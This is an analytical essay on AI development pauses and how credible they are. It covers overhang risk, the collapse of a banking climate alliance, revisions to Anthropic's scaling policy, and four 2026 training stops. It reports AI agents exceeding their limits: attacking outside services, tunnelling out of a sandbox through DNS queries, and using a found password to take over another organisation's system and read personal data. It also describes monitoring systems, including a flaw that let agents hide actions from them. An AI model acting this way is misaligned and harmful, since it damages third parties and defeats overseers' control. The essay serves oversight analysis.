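The Soviet tests of 1961 illustrate an objection to AI pauses. If a pause stops developers from training large models but lets them keep buying chips and improving their methods, they build up unused capacity, which researchers call a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once.

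Suppose better chips and methods make the largest affordable training run four times as effective each year. After a two-year pause on training, the first new run could be 16 times as effective as the last run before the pause. Developers would have reached the same point by that date without the pause, but they would have built at least one model on the way. The pause removes those intermediate models, which researchers could have studied and everyone else could have adapted to.

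Developers would probably not catch up completely after a pause, since they learn a lot from training large models and pay for chips partly with revenue from new ones. But Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, feared that the end of a partial pause could bring progress "much faster than the default" and a fiercer international race, especially if nothing had gone wrong and people felt that the pause's supporters had cried wolf.

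The objection is strongest against narrow pauses. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) thought that a global pause that also covered some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly, but that a Western pause on large training runs alone would have more ambiguous effects. A broader pause leads to a smaller jump in progress when it ends, but it is harder to enforce and puts more people out of work. Barnett adds that governments may be afraid to lift the pause at all if everyone can see the jump coming.

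Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, counts overhangs among the downsides of restraint and still thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. This seems right if people use the time well. Faster progress afterwards might be worth accepting in return for two years of work on monitors, but not for two years of waiting.

The obvious remedy is to restart in steps. Karnofsky's ideal pause would end once it was clear how developers could go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before they went past that point. In the example, they might be allowed a fourfold increase, then have to study the resulting model before the next increase. He thought such a sequence might reasonably last decades. Each step needs a new decision, which gives rivals another chance to break away.

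Karnofsky's examples suggest that a pause's legal basis matters too. He thought a US law halting the largest training runs would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel, enforcement was spotty, and chips and methods kept improving. Developers who expected such a pause to end at the next election would have strong reason to prepare to resume training.

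### Banks that left one at a time

A norm can also weaken without anyone formally ending anything. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, with interim targets for 2030. The alliance grew to more than 140 banks. It never required them to stop lending to oil companies, so it was a loose limit at most.

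GLS, a German ethical bank, left in protest in 2023 because it thought other members were still financing the expansion of fossil fuels. The important exits began on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump's election, when Goldman Sachs left. Five other large US banks had followed by 7 January, and Canadian and Japanese banks soon left too. Most said they would keep pursuing their own climate goals.

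In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature target, but banks kept leaving. HSBC left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work because most of the global banks had gone. Bicchieri's conditional followers behave the same way when they learn that others have stopped complying. The alliance suspended its activities on 27 August and closed on 3 October.

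Competition was only part of the cause. Republican state attorneys general had been investigating the US banks' membership since 2022, and leaving reduced the banks' legal risk. The promises may also have been weak from the start. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks that made net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to high-emitting industries faster than other banks. If members aren't practising restraint, they have little reason to leave, so membership can look healthy until it becomes a burden in itself.

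### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote at the time that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

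The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. In it, the company promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

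Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that they were safe but didn't show that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

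The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Critics answered that a commitment is meant for exactly that situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. A reader of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

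Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, argues that companies should find it difficult to weaken a good policy without a good reason, but that people should judge each revision on its merits rather than automatically count it against the company. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came round to a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise that the company would quietly evade, and welcomed its new obligation to publish regular risk reports. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and worried that other companies would copy the weaker pledge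 without the reports.

The new terms are more believable because they require less of a developer that stops alone, but they are weakest in a close race, when a stopping norm is most needed. Suppose two developers are level and both adopt Anthropic's terms. Neither has a lead, so neither has to delay on that ground. Neither has a strong safety case to match unless the other makes one first. Both could prefer a joint stop and keep their promises without either of them stopping.

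Anthropic has since softened this a little. By July the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and in November Amodei wrote that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Neither statement defines a specific trigger. Anthropic also took steps to slow down in late 2026, so weakening the written pledge didn't end its restraint.

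### Early signs of erosion

Anthropic began loosening its pledge well before February 2026. In the first version, a footnote let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception then applied to ordinary competition as well as emergencies. In February 2026, the main text also tied the pledge to competitors.

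Changes to definitions are harder to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security had to withstand. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model didn't much affect the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first applied its stricter safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates research more than once. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the existing threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later its new policy substituted a higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that this threshold wouldn't be met if progress was constant or slowing overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In November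 METR found that AI's help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models improved, but under the July definition this wouldn't show whether the threshold had been reached.

Anthropic has also made revisions that strengthen its policy. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It also publishes a log of its changes, without which few outsiders could have followed them. A revision deserves more suspicion if it comes when the old rule is about to constrain the company, reduces the company's burden, and needs only the company's own approval.

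A norm is easier to defend if leaving it takes time and an explanation. A bank could leave the climate alliance with a short statement, without saying which promise had become too costly. Once the test-ban treaty is in force, a country that wants to withdraw will have to give six months' notice and state its reasons. Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. Six months' notice of any weaker term would have given staff, rivals and legislators time to respond while the old pledge still applied.

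## Judging whether a stop is real: the AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some AI training twice in 2026. Outsiders learned of all four stops mainly from the companies themselves, which could expect credit from the public and from worried staff for announcing them. Six questions help to judge how much each stop amounted to:

1. Did anyone record the original plan beforehand? If not, a company can describe a training run that was always due in January as a delay.
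2. What exactly stopped? "Training" can mean one run, one method or everything on the company's computers.
3. What did it cost? A company that intended to race could also afford a stop that cost nothing.
4. Who decides when work restarts, and by what standard?
5. Can an outsider check any of this?
6. Did rivals match the stop or exploit it?

A stop can do badly on these tests and still be genuine. But outsiders then have to take the company's word for it, and rivals have less evidence when deciding whether to stop too.

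| Test | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September to October | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record of the plan | No public date for the largest run | Work was already under way | Work was already under way | Prospectus disclosed a delay in October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Riskier training environments and some hacking tests | The start of pretraining for the next model |
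| Cost | Two weeks, plus lasting monitoring costs | Up to 11 days, and one abandoned model | No figure | At least six weeks on one run |
| Who decided the restart | OpenAI | OpenAI, on conditions it had announced | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Outside check | Evaluators reviewed monitoring, not the pause | Partial, through a software flaw made public | None known | Possible, because METR is inside the company |
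| Rivals | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents | Anthropic released a model during the pause | OpenAI paused some work after its own incident | Google kept releasing models |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services that OpenAI didn't name. Early tests also suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

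Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each workload individually before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives no start or end date for the two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*.

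OpenAI kept training and testing at a smaller scale during the pause, partly to find out whether its new safeguards worked. Pretraining may have continued throughout, since OpenAI doesn't mention it in the August statement.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work being monitored. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This extra computing continues after the pause, so it is better evidence of a lasting change than the two-week pause is, although the figure is OpenAI's own.

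OpenAI also set a rule for future stops. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". By OpenAI's account, people have to carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page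 report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers studied the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so their work can't confirm which training runs stopped or for how long.

The August pause was therefore clearly described and had a plausible cause, but OpenAI is the only source for its length. It was also narrower than the phrase "paused training" implies.

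### OpenAI's 11 days

The next stop began with an agent that was training on a search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), its search tool returned useless results on 20 September, and the agent started testing its network access. It found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The chatbot answered a test question with "The capital of France is Paris", and the agent sent 18 more questions the same way.

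OpenAI's monitors raised an alert. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. OpenAI had announced that limit less than five weeks earlier.

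OpenAI then stopped much more of its work than it had in August. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had staged further attacks on its own systems. Outsiders knew these conditions during the pause. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had got out, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning a model is a more lasting loss than pausing for a few days, because the company can't recover the work it put in.

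The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It decided to pause everything else later, so the full pause was probably somewhat shorter than 11 days.

Some of OpenAI's work during the pause left evidence outside the company. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sealed environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. That record, which outsiders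 can look up, supports the claim that OpenAI had been looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show when the agents found the flaw or how many of OpenAI's chips were idle.

The most serious fault was that OpenAI didn't disclose its 1 October restart until 23 October. For those three weeks, a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have believed that OpenAI was still stopped. If the rival later learned the truth, it would trust the next announcement less. OpenAI could have avoided this with little effort by publishing a one-line notice on the day it restarted.

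It is also unclear who approved the restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage of development, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording would allow the people running the training to restart it without asking either body.

This stop has the clearest scope of the four and the only restart condition that outsiders knew in advance. OpenAI later called it costly, and the abandoned model makes that credible, but the company hasn't shown how far the stop set it back.

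### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's first stop also followed accidents during tests. The company had switched off its models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do, and a testing partner left them connected to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four models reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. While trying to finish an impossible task, one of them found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data.

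Anthropic suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It said in a post on 31 August that this had lasted several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by then the company had restarted most of the paused work under new safeguards. Fortune reports that one safeguard scans a model's actions and blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, then ends the task and alerts a person.

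Pausing only the dangerous environments was a sensible response to this kind of accident, and Anthropic should not be faulted for continuing its other training. But the size of the stop depends on how much of its training normally took place in those environments. Anthropic gave up very little if the share was 2 per cent, but a lot if it was 40 per cent. Without that figure or exact dates, outsiders can conclude that Anthropic changed how it trains models, but they can tell very little about how much it gave up.

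### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic's second stop, the most discussed of the four, was strictly speaking a postponement of work that the company hadn't begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, in which he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei said this would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to copy it.

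Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors five weeks earlier. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, it reported that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, the newsletter that had dismissed Anthropic's June offer to slow down, accepts this as evidence that something really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also predates the November start that Anthropic gave up, so the company didn't invent the delay at the end of November to explain a run that was already late.

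The length of the delay isn't clear from the prospectus. A delay from November to January could last anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). Amodei's "at least six weeks" rules out anything under 42 days, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date.

The stated purpose also makes the delay harder to read as a sacrifice. According to Hindustan Times, the filing describes the aim as protecting the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Preventing theft reduces the danger from a stolen model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable commercial asset, so a company with no interest in safety might have waited too.

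Anthropic alone decides when the new run begins. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic hasn't published a standard for judging that progress. METR's evaluators have been inside Anthropic since October, so Tech Trenches goes too far in concluding that no outsider could audit the calendar. METR could ask to see the earlier schedule, check the records of how Anthropic used the reserved chips instead, and publish two sentences on what it found. This would settle most of the argument without revealing anything about the model.

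Anthropic also appears to have done more alone than it had led investors to expect. In the prospectus that thezvi read as leaving most pacing to the whole industry, Anthropic also disclosed a delay that no other company had agreed to match. The two positions are compatible, because delaying one run by a month or two is much less than pacing an industry. Still, the delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a limited disadvantage.

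### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week standstill would use up about 46 per cent of a three-month (13-week) lead.

METR's measure of how long a task models can complete gives another estimate of the progress lost in a pause. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that this task horizon was doubling roughly every four months. Six weeks is about 0.345 of four months, so the horizon would grow by about 27 per cent in that time (2^0.345 ≈ 1.27). If a company's best model could handle ten-hour tasks and the company then made no progress for six weeks, it would still be at ten hours when an uninterrupted company had reached 12.7.

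| Length of a complete standstill | Share of a three-month lead | Growth in task horizon forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Two weeks | 15% | 8% |
| Six weeks | 46% | 27% |

These are upper estimates, because none of the four stops was a complete standstill. Anthropic delayed one large run, but its researchers could still improve existing models through reinforcement learning and test ideas on smaller models. Some of those ideas should make the delayed run better. If half the company's usual progress came from work that continued, the six-week delay would set it back as much as a three-week standstill. It would lose 23 per cent of a three-month lead and growth of about 13 per cent.

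The chips needn't have been idle either, because Anthropic could use them during a delay to answer customers' requests or train other models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and owes the money whatever happens to its business, so a delay doesn't reduce the bill.

A late model could also reduce Anthropic's sales. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the same share applied, about $6.2 billion of that came from recent models. If selling an ageing model for six more weeks cut those sales by a tenth, Anthropic would lose about $600 million. The loss would begin only when the delayed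 model should have gone on sale, which is one reason nobody can yet tell how much this delay cost.

### Whether it was just an ordinary delay

AI companies often miss dates for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI couldn't release GPT-4.5 to all its paying subscribers at once because it had run out of graphics processors. In May that year the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its Behemoth model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A company in either position might prefer to say it had delayed out of caution.

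Meta's later delay of Muse is hard to classify because the safety explanation also helped Mark Zuckerberg's case against a pact. Test results from the delay would be more convincing than the explanation if they showed that the model did its work well but failed on safety. OpenAI described something close to this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The ordinary explanations don't fit OpenAI's two pauses very well. Both followed a specific accident, and in September OpenAI interrupted work in progress, which would be a wasteful way to hide a shortage of chips. The ordinary explanations fit Anthropic's delay better, because a run that hasn't started can be late for many reasons. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the models' later training anyway.

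Tech Trenches makes a related objection that Anthropic released everything it sells on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The dates are suggestive, but they don't bear on the delay because those models had finished pretraining before the postponed run was due to begin. Any effect of the delay would appear in 2027 as a longer gap before the next generation of models. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. Outsiders can observe this hold more easily than the training delay, and it affects products that could be earning money.

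Anthropic's defenders point to other sacrifices. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, notes that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. This could matter more than the six weeks if it lasts, because those researchers would otherwise help build every later model. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In the November essay he says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points".

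Mowshowitz accepts only part of this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision by circumstances outsiders can't easily see. The strongest example of the first is that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and so earned less from a finished model than it could have. This happened before the delay, so it supports Amodei's general credibility but doesn't confirm what happened to the November run.

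Some of StanislavKrym's other readers thought Anthropic would be foolish to fake a pause. One argued that the company would lose trust for a minor gain, and another that an employee would expose the deception. Both arguments are somewhat persuasive, because hundreds of people must know whether a large training run has started. But the second depends on staff feeling safe enough to speak up, and their legal protection is patchy.

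### How rivals and investors reacted

The two companies' summer pauses overlapped, but each company was responding mainly to its own models' break-ins, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. The pauses show that similar accidents can lead rivals to take similar precautions, but that isn't yet a stopping norm.

Rivals didn't visibly match the later stops. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the accident that began OpenAI's 11-day pause. OpenAI set out its ideas for common safety standards on the same day as Amodei's November essay, but did not announce a matching delay in that statement. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, and says the model ranks first on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker quotes one reaction to the essay that contrasted Google's possible progress towards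 self-improving AI with Amodei's request that the government stop it.

Neither release is good evidence that a rival exploited a stop. Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI had announced its broader pause. Neon came out before Amodei's essay. The prospectus had revealed the delay three weeks before Neon's release, but Google can't have built a frontier model in that time. The releases show that neither company was holding back finished products out of solidarity. Better evidence of exploitation would be a rival bringing forward a large training run after hearing of the delay, or using the delay to win over customers and staff.

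Anthropic's share price is an even weaker guide. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November, and Tech Trenches inferred that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. But at the close that day, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay, and other traders could buy in the morning to sell to them later. The morning rise also doesn't show where the shares closed. Investors had known since the prospectus that pretraining would start more than a month late, so the price should already have reflected most of any loss they expected from the delay.
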